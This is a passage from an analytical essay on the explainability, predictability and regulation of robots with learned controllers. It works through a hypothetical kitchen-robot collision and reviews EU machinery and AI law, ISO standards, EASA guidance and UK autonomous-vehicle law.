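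Some bioethicists make a similar argument from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. But surgeons had a plausible explanation of why removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, and they harmed many patients before trials showed that the explanation was wrong. These bioethicists argue that where we know little about causes, a careful trial is better evidence than a good explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because we can read it may lead to deaths. They think regulators should instead approve each system only for the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve drugs for particular illnesses. Other ethicists reply that a slightly less accurate but readable system may do patients more good, for instance if doctors can tell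 when to overrule it.

The comparison with drugs supports strict limits on where a robot may work. Aspirin stays the same molecule, but a robot's supplier may replace its controller next month, and two kitchens can differ more than two patients do.

So safety does require some prediction. A restaurant owner needs to know how hard the robot could hit someone in a kitchen like hers and how often that is likely to happen, but she does not need to predict each movement.

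### Whether opacity is to blame

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, argues against neural networks in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017). Engineers certify aircraft autopilots on the assumption that the autopilots will never change, so a system that keeps learning invalidates its certificate. Winfield adds that nobody can examine a trained network's internal structure and discover why it made a particular decision. He considers the safety of learning systems a hard but not hopeless problem. His solution to opacity is to use AI without neural networks, even if progress is slower. This would probably also require new laws, such as a ban on driverless cars whose autopilots lack a safety certificate.

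Freezing the controller solves the problem with the certificate. Verification programs partly solve the problem with internal structure, at least for small networks. They cannot yet handle the large networks that steer robots by camera, so Winfield's caution is still reasonable for those. But avoiding neural networks would not help engineers foresee when a cook will step out from behind the fridge, and a simpler learned program could have the same gaps in its training.

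Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly beyond understanding. We can study its design, including what its makers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and why they thought the result was good enough. We can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. A company that puts a robot in a kitchen should have a reason to believe it will work there, and outsiders can demand to know that reason. Kroll calls using the robot without one malpractice. He attributes opacity mainly to unequal power, since the company can find out how its robot performs but the cook who works beside it usually can't.

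Kroll therefore rejects inscrutability as an excuse. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but we punish those who fall below an accepted standard of care. He wants companies to state their assumptions, test them in the real world, and keep measuring in case the world changes. He opposes an individual right to explanation, partly because an account of one decision reveals little about a system's overall effects. For example, we cannot learn how often a robot collides with people from an explanation of one collision.

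Kroll goes too far when he writes that people consider the behaviours of any artefact while they design and build it. The supplier who recorded only cooks in white aprons never considered what the robot would do around cooks in black aprons. Kroll could reply that the supplier should have tested more widely, but the tests would have included black aprons only if somebody had thought of them.

Billard and colleagues want explanations, but much of the technical work they recommend makes robots more predictable by other means. They favour combining learning with physics models and with control methods that have proven guarantees. For example, engineers can penalise a controller during training whenever it violates a stability condition. This can limit what the controller does without making its weights easier to read.

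### Unfaithful explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) agrees that opaque models are dangerous but denies that explaining them makes them safe. In machine learning, an "explanation" is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so any explanation of a model we still need must be wrong in some situations.

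The situations where an explanation doesn't match the network may be the ones that matter most. Suppose a simple model of the kitchen robot is the rule "brake for people", which matches the network's commands in 99% of test scenes. If cooks in dark clothes appear in the other 1%, the rule wrongly predicts that the robot will brake for them. An inspector who saw only the 99% figure would probably be reassured.

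An explanation can also match an opaque model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In the kitchen, the rules "brake for people" and "brake for white cloth" produce the same commands as long as everyone wears white.

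Engineers often explain image networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". A map that highlighted a cook's chest would be equally consistent with a network that recognises people and one that recognises aprons.

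Such maps may also apply to only one picture. Galois describes a model turtle that researchers painted so that Google's image classifier nearly always labelled it a rifle. If a change too small for people to notice can reverse a network's answer, an explanation for one camera frame may not apply to the next.

Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, avoided part of this problem for two simulated machines controlled by neural networks: a pendulum that a motor has to balance and a vessel that has to dock in a harbour. Their explanations describe how the situation would have to differ for the network to give a different command. They found such situations using a decision tree that imitates the network, then ran the network itself on each one and reported the command it gave. The explanation is therefore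 true of the network, even where the tree imitates it badly.

Some of these true explanations were useless because they described situations that cannot occur. The pendulum's network receives the horizontal and vertical position of the rod's free end as separate numbers. An explanation that changes only one of them nearly always describes a rod of a different length. Gjærum and colleagues suggest giving the tree the rod's angle instead, or adding the rod's length as a constraint. Writing constraints that rule out every impossible picture of a kitchen would be much harder.

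### Unearned trust

People may trust a robot more because it explains itself, whether or not the explanation is true. Kroll points out that a system explains both its right and its wrong answers, and that people are more inclined to believe an answer from a machine. In their survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) add that people commonly assume robots do not lie and that what robots know is correct. In the rescue-team experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants could not reliably detect false statements in the explanations they read.

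Misplaced trust in an explanation could cause accidents. A cook who normally keeps out of the robot's way might walk in front of it after reading on its screen that it slows down for people. If it slows down only for people wearing white, he would have been safer without the explanation.

Kroll recommends checking whether explanations help people and machines do a particular task better together. In a kitchen, researchers could compare near misses with and without the screen. Gjærum and colleagues measured how quickly they could compute explanations, and Zhang and colleagues measured predictions, but neither study measured accidents. The evidence from robots does not yet show that explanations make people safer.

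### Readable controllers instead

If explanations of opaque models are unreliable, lawmakers could require models that people can read directly. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

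Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict new arrests about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team compared differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which revealed false assumptions and errors in the data.

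Grieman and Early hold the opposite view, that readable models are not powerful enough for the complex tasks people now expect of AI. The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Rudin's best examples use data that already mean something to people, such as ages and numbers of arrests, unlike the pixels from a robot's camera. Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks designers can build some forms of it into image networks without losing accuracy.

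Even for simple robots, Rudin's ban could prohibit the more robust controller. In the pendulum experiments by Cyranka and colleagues, a readable formula almost matched a large network in the training simulator but did far worse in another simulator. A regulator who applied the ban using only the training simulator's scores would have prohibited the network. Regulators would therefore have to compare controllers in changed conditions as well as familiar ones. Rudin's reporting rule is less risky, because a buyer could see that a readable alternative exists and still choose the network for its robustness.

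### Explaining decisions or explaining machines

Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on the harm an action causes, not on how the decision was made. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. By this reasoning, a duty to explain every learned controller would be misdirected, because it would cover a robot that sorts parcels in a locked cage but not a hand-written program that broke somebody's wrist.

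Robbins worries that a broad duty to explain would keep useful systems off the market. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot do harm, because patients whose cases it misses are no worse off than they would be without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might stop noticing such cases themselves if they come to rely on the program. Cooks could similarly become careless around a robot that almost always stops.

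Robbins's other main argument is that requiring explanations creates a catch-22. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, a person must already know which reasons would justify the decision. But anyone who knows those reasons can write them into an ordinary program, he says, so there is no need for machine learning.

This may work for loans, but it fails for robots with cameras. The restaurant owner knows that the robot should brake for people, whatever they wear, but she cannot write a program that finds people in an array of pixels. Galois makes this point about driving. The rule that a pedestrian on a crossing means danger takes one line to write, but recognising pedestrians from every angle and in all kinds of weather is hard. If an explanation revealed that the robot brakes for white cloth, the owner would know that something was wrong, even though she could not replace the network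 with rules of her own.

Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. Read strictly, this would ban learned controllers from kitchens, since a kitchen robot can hurt someone with almost any movement. He is more lenient about a network that decides which moles need a biopsy, because it outperforms dermatologists and they can't easily say what a malignant mole looks like either. He notes that the network does worse on dark skin, and treats this as a problem with its performance rather than its lack of explanations. We could treat black aprons the same way, by measuring how reliably the robot brakes for people in different clothes.

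Engineers can also divide the decisions between a safety layer and the network. If a simple rule decides when the robot must stop, the decision most likely to injure someone is easy to explain, and the network still does the work that nobody knows how to program by hand.

### One collision and five uses of an explanation

People who call for explanations may want them for different purposes. The table shows what each purpose requires. "Mechanism" means an account of how the controller turns sensor readings into commands, and a "signal" is a light or display that shows where the robot is about to go.

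| Purpose | Mechanism | Log | Signal | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in the design | Helpful | Helpful | No | Essential |
| Supporting an assessor's safety argument | Sometimes | Helpful | No | Essential |
| Letting people anticipate the next move | No | No | Essential | To check the signal |
| Investigating an accident | Sometimes | Essential | No | Helpful |
| Answering an injured person | Rarely | Essential | No | Essential |

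Suppose the restaurant's robot hits a new cook in a black apron and breaks his wrist. According to the log, the robot was moving at 1 metre a second when he came into view 2 metres away, walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second. It began to brake when he was 0.6 metres away and was still moving at about half a metre a second when it hit him.

The supplier's engineers feed the recorded pictures into a copy of the network, and it brakes late again. When they change the apron in the pictures to white, the copy brakes almost as soon as the cook appears. They have found the fault without reading any weights, though somebody who had studied the mechanism might have suspected it before the accident. Rudin describes a medical network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She argues that a readable model, or even an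 explained one, would have exposed this. However the engineers find the fault, they still need to retrain the controller and test it on many kinds of clothing to see whether the correction worked.

**Supporting the safety argument.** Before the robot went on sale, an assessor had to decide whether it was safe enough. Kroll explains that developers in safety-critical industries write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Whether the document has to explain how the network works depends on the supplier's argument. If the supplier claims that the network recognises people by their shape, the assessor needs evidence that it does. If the supplier relies on a laser scanner that triggers the brakes at the 1.31-metre stopping distance, she can ignore the network and check the scanner, the brakes and the floor. In either case, a list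 of the clothes worn in the tests would have shown her that nobody had tried a black apron.

The cook and the robot were approaching each other at 2.6 metres a second, so he had less than 0.8 seconds to react from the moment he appeared. Gjærum and colleagues computed an explanation for the pendulum in an average of 0.21 seconds, which they say is faster than a person could interpret it. The cook would not have had time to read an explanation. A line of light on the floor, showing the robot's path for the next two seconds, might have made him stop before he walked round the fridge door. The controller only has to pass its planned path to the light, and engineers have to test that the robot follows the line.

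Sakai and Nagai cite researchers who project a robot's planned behaviour in this way. They distinguish questions about what a robot is doing from questions about how and why. The cook only needed to know what the robot was about to do. Someone at home who asks for a cold drink and sees the robot go to the pantry instead of the fridge has time to ask why, and the robot can reply that somebody drank the last cold one this morning.

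**Investigating the accident.** Investigators need the sensor recordings, the commands, the times and the exact version of the software. The distances in the log show that the robot could have stopped if it had reacted when the cook appeared, so investigators can rule out that he stepped out too late. Without the camera pictures, they could not have replayed the accident with a white apron. Kroll says that engineers can build any system so that others can reproduce what it did, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. The mechanism becomes important if the replay gives no clear answer, for instance if the robot brakes late for some black aprons and not for others.

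The cook may want to know why the robot hit him, whether somebody should have prevented it, and whether it will happen again. Robbins notes that a purely causal account, such as saying that certain features of a picture resembled features of the training images, satisfies nobody. The log can show the cook that the robot had time to stop. The test records can show him that the supplier had tested the robot only with white aprons, and new tests can show whether the fault remains. Kroll argues that explanations should cover the decisions people made during design, because information about them is always available. A court could use the same records to judge whether the supplier should have foreseen the accident.

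If the law required only "an explanation", the cook might get none of this. The supplier could comply by sending him a photo of himself with his apron highlighted. Rudin complains that European data-protection law is similarly vague about whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

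## What current law and standards ask of robot makers

From 20 January 2027, anyone who supplies the restaurant's robot in the EU will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers most robots. It excludes cars and aircraft, which have their own rules, as well as military robots, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and many household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners.

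The Regulation states its safety requirements in general terms and leaves the technical details to standards, which are voluntary. But if a robot complies with a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the robot meets the requirements the standard covers.

### What the supplier has to provide

The table sorts the Regulation's main duties by what they demand.

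| Demand | Duty on the maker | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Where relevant, design the robot to communicate "what it is going to do and why" | Operators |
| Documentation | Assess the risks and, where appropriate, describe the data, development and testing behind safety functions that rely on sensors | Authorities and outside assessors |
| Code | Hand over the source code or programming logic of safety software if an authority needs it to check compliance | Authorities |
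| Logs | Enable the robot to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, and a record of interventions and safety software versions for five | Authorities |
| Signals | Give a warning light or sound before start-up if there is no other way to ensure that the danger zone is empty | People in the danger zone |
| Tests | Report the tests that support the safety claims and, where applicable, let users test the safety functions | Authorities and users |
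| Limits | Keep the robot within its defined task and movement space | Everyone nearby |
| Outside assessment | Submit certain learned safety systems to an independent body | The assessor |

The duties on explanation, movement limits and decision data apply only to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour or logic, a phrase whose meaning is disputed.

The duty to explain is one of the rules on ergonomics, and its purpose is to reduce operators' discomfort and stress. Operators are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, so a cook who only walks past the robot is probably not one of them. A display that read "Going to the dishwasher because the rack is full" would arguably satisfy the duty, even though it doesn't show how the network recognises people.

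An authority that asked for the network's source code might learn little from it. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". That definition covers the short program that runs the network, but not the ten million weights. The weights may count as "programming logic", which the Regulation does not define. If the authority obtained them, it could test a copy of the network, as the supplier's engineers did after the collision. A description of the training data might help more, because a list of the clothes worn in the recordings would show that everyone wore white. But the supplier has to describe only the general characteristics of the data, and only "where appropriate".

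The logs are kept only to show authorities that the robot complies, and these provisions give the injured cook no right to see them. The provisions also don't specify which data about a decision the robot must record. A log of distances and braking commands might satisfy them, even without the camera pictures the engineers needed for their replay.

Makers also have to assess the foreseeable risks that come from a robot's surroundings. Most of the safety requirements apply to use "under the conditions foreseen by the manufacturer or in foreseeable abnormal situations". A wet kitchen floor is clearly foreseeable. A cook in a black apron is too, if the test is what the supplier could have foreseen rather than what it did foresee. The limit on movement can protect people even when something happens that nobody foresaw. If the robot cannot leave the corridor between the kitchen and the dishwasher,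 guests in the dining room are safe from it whatever its network has learned.

### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The strictest duty is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to check products. This duty applies to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

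This rule covers only systems that ensure safety functions, which excludes many learned controllers. If a laser scanner with ordinary software triggers the robot's brakes, the network that steers the robot does not ensure a safety function, so the rule does not require anyone to assess it, however opaque it is. The rule may apply if the network itself recognises people and brakes for them, or if a learned controller keeps a humanoid upright, since a humanoid can injure people by falling.

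The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out. The term could cover only systems that keep learning during use, or any system whose behaviour was learned, including a network frozen after training.

The preamble to the Machinery Regulation supports both readings. Lawmakers wrote that outside assessment should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, which favours the first reading. So does the instruction to assess risks from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. But nobody programmed the network's responses in the usual sense, and a frozen network can have all four of the properties that led lawmakers to require outside assessment: "data dependency, opacity, autonomy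 and connectivity".

Intertek favours the second reading. It argues that the Regulation is about what a system can do, not only when it learns, and that the first reading would leave out most machine-learning systems because their parameters are fixed once they are in use. Intertek would gain business from the second reading, because more makers would need an assessment.

Under the first reading, the hazard is a controller that keeps learning while in use. Winfield worried about this in autopilots, and Matthias's Mars rover example is based on it. A company could avoid this route to outside assessment by freezing its network before the sale. Freezing keeps test results valid for longer, but it does not fill any gaps in the training data. The robot arm that never left its rest position and the one that opened the wrong drawer both had frozen controllers.

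Under the second reading, the hazard is that behaviour comes from data. This fits the experiments better, but it still does not separate opaque controllers from readable ones. The restaurant's two-number braking formula would need an outside assessment because its numbers came from recordings, even though anyone can read it. A braking program with 100,000 hand-written rules would not need one on this ground, even if nobody could follow it.

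A notified body would examine the design, the documents and a sample robot, and carry out or commission tests. Its certificate lasts for at most five years. If the supplier later retrains the network in a way that may affect compliance, it must tell the notified body and get additional approval. This rule is sensible for frozen networks, because retraining can change every weight. The rule that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment is weaker, because the Machinery Regulation counts an alteration as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A supplier can plan a monthly update without knowing how it will change the robot's behaviour around black aprons.

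Official guidance may settle what "self-evolving" means. An editorial group with a subgroup on AI is writing a guide to the Regulation, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April. The Commission told the meeting that the guide will not be binding. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says some draft chapters are already public but warns that they may still change.

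### How machinery moved within the AI Act

Until July 2026, robots were also due to come directly under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Annex I of the Act lists other EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI systems in products covered by Section A laws must also meet the AI Act's own requirements. For products covered by Section B laws, most of the Act does not apply directly, and officials instead write its requirements into each sector's rules.

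The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. These acts must reflect the following parts of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028:

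- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, training and test data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17 on quality management and Article 19 on keeping logs.
- Article 72 on monitoring products after they go on sale, and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

The data rules address gaps in training, and the robustness rules address changed conditions. Monitoring and incident reports can reveal situations that nobody anticipated. Only the transparency rule is mainly about opacity. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and a lack of transparency as separate risks, which suggests that its drafters saw them as different problems.

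The official reasons for the move are that the two laws might overlap and that machinery is a specialised sector. Without it, a maker would have had to satisfy two sets of rules about the same braking system. Lawmakers also wanted protection to stay consistent with the AI Act, and the Commission must ensure this when it writes the delegated acts.

The main drawback of the new arrangement is uncertainty. Under the old one, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to robots automatically from their start date. Now the Commission must first write new requirements in delegated acts. Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so the change creates no gap unless the Commission is late, in which case robots will have no equivalent requirements until it finishes. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before the delegated acts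 are required to apply.

Preparations for AI were still at an early stage in April 2026. According to the European Commission's minutes, experts had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing machinery standards with the new Regulation. Participants worried that the standards only partly cover the Regulation's requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. Guidance on these two topics was still pending. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating over the AI Act, so the delegated acts were not yet on the agenda. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

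The dispute about frozen networks could also determine which robots the delegated acts cover. A safety component counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if its product requires an outside assessment. If a frozen braking network is not self-evolving, it may therefore be exempt from both the assessment and the extra requirements, unless the robot falls into another listed category. Devices that detect people are listed, but their makers can avoid using a notified body by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published in May, offers a general method for deciding such cases because the products are too varied for a complete list.

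### A forklift with two networks

Regulation 2026/1744 also changed what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider decides the intended purpose. According to the preamble, a system meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function.

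A driverless forklift might have two learned networks. One detects people and triggers the brakes, so it is a safety component. The other plans routes so that loads arrive sooner. It has no safety function, but it would still count as a safety component if its failure endangered somebody, for example by sending the forklift off a loading dock.

A planner that works exactly as intended is a harder case. Suppose it has learned that the quickest route passes a blind corner beside the changing rooms, and it sends the forklift there just as the shift ends. Nothing has failed, but the braking network has less time to detect each worker and may eventually detect one too late. Whether the special requirements cover the planner depends on whether authorities call this a malfunction. If they don't, the forklift's maker still has to consider the corner in its general risk assessment, but may not have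 to meet the AI requirements for the planner's data and robustness.

An engineer might learn from the planner's weights that it tends to choose that corner, but could find this out more easily from a map of the routes it chose in the past month. The engineer would also need to know when the shift ends.

### What Article 13 means by transparency

The AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations of high-risk systems in Article 13, which requires them to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the people or organisations that use a system in their work, so in the kitchen the deployer is the restaurant's owner, not the cook.

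The article requires makers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the system's output. Where appropriate, they must include information about how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and about its training and test data. The article does not require anyone to explain how a network turns pictures into commands.

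Article 13 fits a program that gives advice better than it fits a robot. A doctor can interpret a diagnostic program's score before deciding whether to act on it. The robot's network outputs motor commands, which the robot carries out before its owner can interpret them. She makes her decisions earlier, when she chooses where the robot may work, how fast it may go and what her staff should wear. For those decisions, she needs to know that the supplier tested the robot only with white aprons, and a strict reading of Article 13 would entitle her to be told.

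Since the move to Section B, Article 13 applies to robots only through the delegated acts, which must "reflect" it. The Commission could therefore write a rule that suits machines better, such as a duty to publish the conditions the tests covered. It does not have to carry over Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, such as those on hiring and credit.

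### Unforeseen situations on the road

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because a system's design is inadequate for a situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a car may miss a pedestrian because low sun dazzles its camera, even though the camera works properly and the software has no bug. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems.

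ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may encounter by whether they are hazardous and whether its engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting where and when the system may operate. They must also search for unknown hazardous situations and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. If the standard were applied to the kitchen, the black apron would be an unknown hazard until somebody tried it. It would then be a known hazard, which the supplier could remove by retraining the network and testing it again.

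Nobody can list unknown situations, but engineers can estimate how often they will meet one. The delivery robot that could encounter 1,000 kinds of rare situation had met about 95 of them after 10,000 trips. About 90 of those kinds would have occurred exactly once. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next trip will bring a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of trips:

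90 / 10,000 = 0.9%

In this example, the estimate is almost exactly right. About 905 kinds remain unseen, and each occurs on one trip in 100,000, which also gives 0.9%. The method, called Good–Turing estimation after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, does not show what the new situations will be or how many are dangerous. It also assumes that future trips resemble past ones. But the maker would learn that its robot is still likely to meet something new about once every 110 trips, which is useful to know before removing the human supervisor.

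This approach addresses unpredictability that comes from the environment, the task, and gaps in what the system learned. It works the same way whether or not people can read the program. An engineer may look inside a network to find new hazards to test, but the standard focuses mainly on how the car behaves across the situations it will meet.

### Explainability in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, asks more directly for explanations. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. It treats explainability as people's ability to get understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

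EASA distinguishes between engineers and certifiers, who need this information during development; investigators, who need it after an incident; and pilots and air traffic controllers, who need it while they work. Each group can receive a different account, so a pilot does not have to study the evidence that convinced the certifier. We similarly sorted explanations of the kitchen collision by their use.

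Explanations are more useful in a cockpit than in a kitchen. A pilot advised to divert to another airport often has minutes to consider the advice, knows a great deal about flying and can refuse. The cook has less than a second and no authority over the robot. Some decisions in the air also leave no time for discussion. A pilot who has to climb at once to avoid another aircraft needs a clear instruction, and can ask for the reasons after landing.

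Besides explanations, EASA requires applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the trained model. The guidance therefore addresses gaps in training as well as opacity. It concentrates on models that engineers freeze before approval, and leaves learning in service for later. EASA evidently thinks that frozen networks still need special scrutiny, whereas the first reading of "self-evolving" would imply that frozen networks in machinery do not.

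EU law ties aviation less closely to the AI Act than it ties machinery. Under Regulation 2026/1744, officials who write aviation rules for AI safety components must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "into account". For machinery, the Commission must ensure that the new rules reflect those requirements.

### Standards for robots

Standards for industrial robots mostly limit what a robot can do to people, whatever its program. The main one, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second part covers the complete installation, including the tools, the layout and the people nearby. Approving the arm alone is not enough, because an arm that is safe with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a knife. The standard also limits how hard robots that work in contact with people may press or strike different parts of the body.

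Like a slipping clutch, these limits make injuries less likely without addressing opacity or gaps in training.

Standards that rely on fences are harder to apply to robots that move around. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing the risks of machinery, would allow other solutions where fixed guards, or movable guards that stop the machine when opened, are not practical. According to the European Commission's minutes of the April meeting, France argued that this appears to conflict with the Machinery Regulation's rules on physical barriers. Some participants replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The participants agreed that the draft needs improvement. A robot that carries plates through a kitchen cannot do its job behind a fence, so its maker will want to know which alternatives authorities will accept.

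Humanoid robots do not yet have their own standard. An ISO group is working on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. The group has to specify a safe response for machines that can fall over when they lose power, and it does not expect to publish the standard before mid-2028. Until then, makers can apply parts of existing standards and justify the rest in their own risk assessments. The EU's delegated acts on AI are also due around mid-2028, so the first humanoids in European workplaces may arrive before either set of rules.

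Better accident records would help with all of these rules. The Commission has ordered a study of accidents involving high-risk machinery, partly because it has the power to change the list of machines that need an outside assessment. At the April meeting, participants asked the researchers to examine whether the machine was at fault in each accident. But the available data mostly concern accidents at work, and according to the minutes, national records are inconsistent and give limited detail. A record containing only "struck by robot" would not show whether a readable controller would have made a difference.

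### Judging cars by how they drive

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a standard of performance, so understanding how a car's controller works is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it.

The Act grew out of a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The commissions recommended that a company seeking authorisation submit a safety case, the same kind of document as the assurance case that Kroll describes. The company could use simulations, proofs, test drives and an account of how the software works, as long as together they supported the conclusion that the vehicle is safe enough.

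Under the British approach, a car fails if it drives worse than a careful person, whether the cause is fog, missing training data or an opaque network. This is hard to measure in advance. Deaths are too rare for test drives to show whether a car meets the standard, so a company's safety case has to rely largely on simulations and less serious crashes.

The Act therefore also provides for checks after authorisation. Regulators can demand information from the companies and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Specially appointed inspectors can investigate what caused an incident, without deciding who was to blame. If a car hits a pedestrian in a dark coat, inspectors can ask for the recordings and look for the same fault in other cars running the same software.
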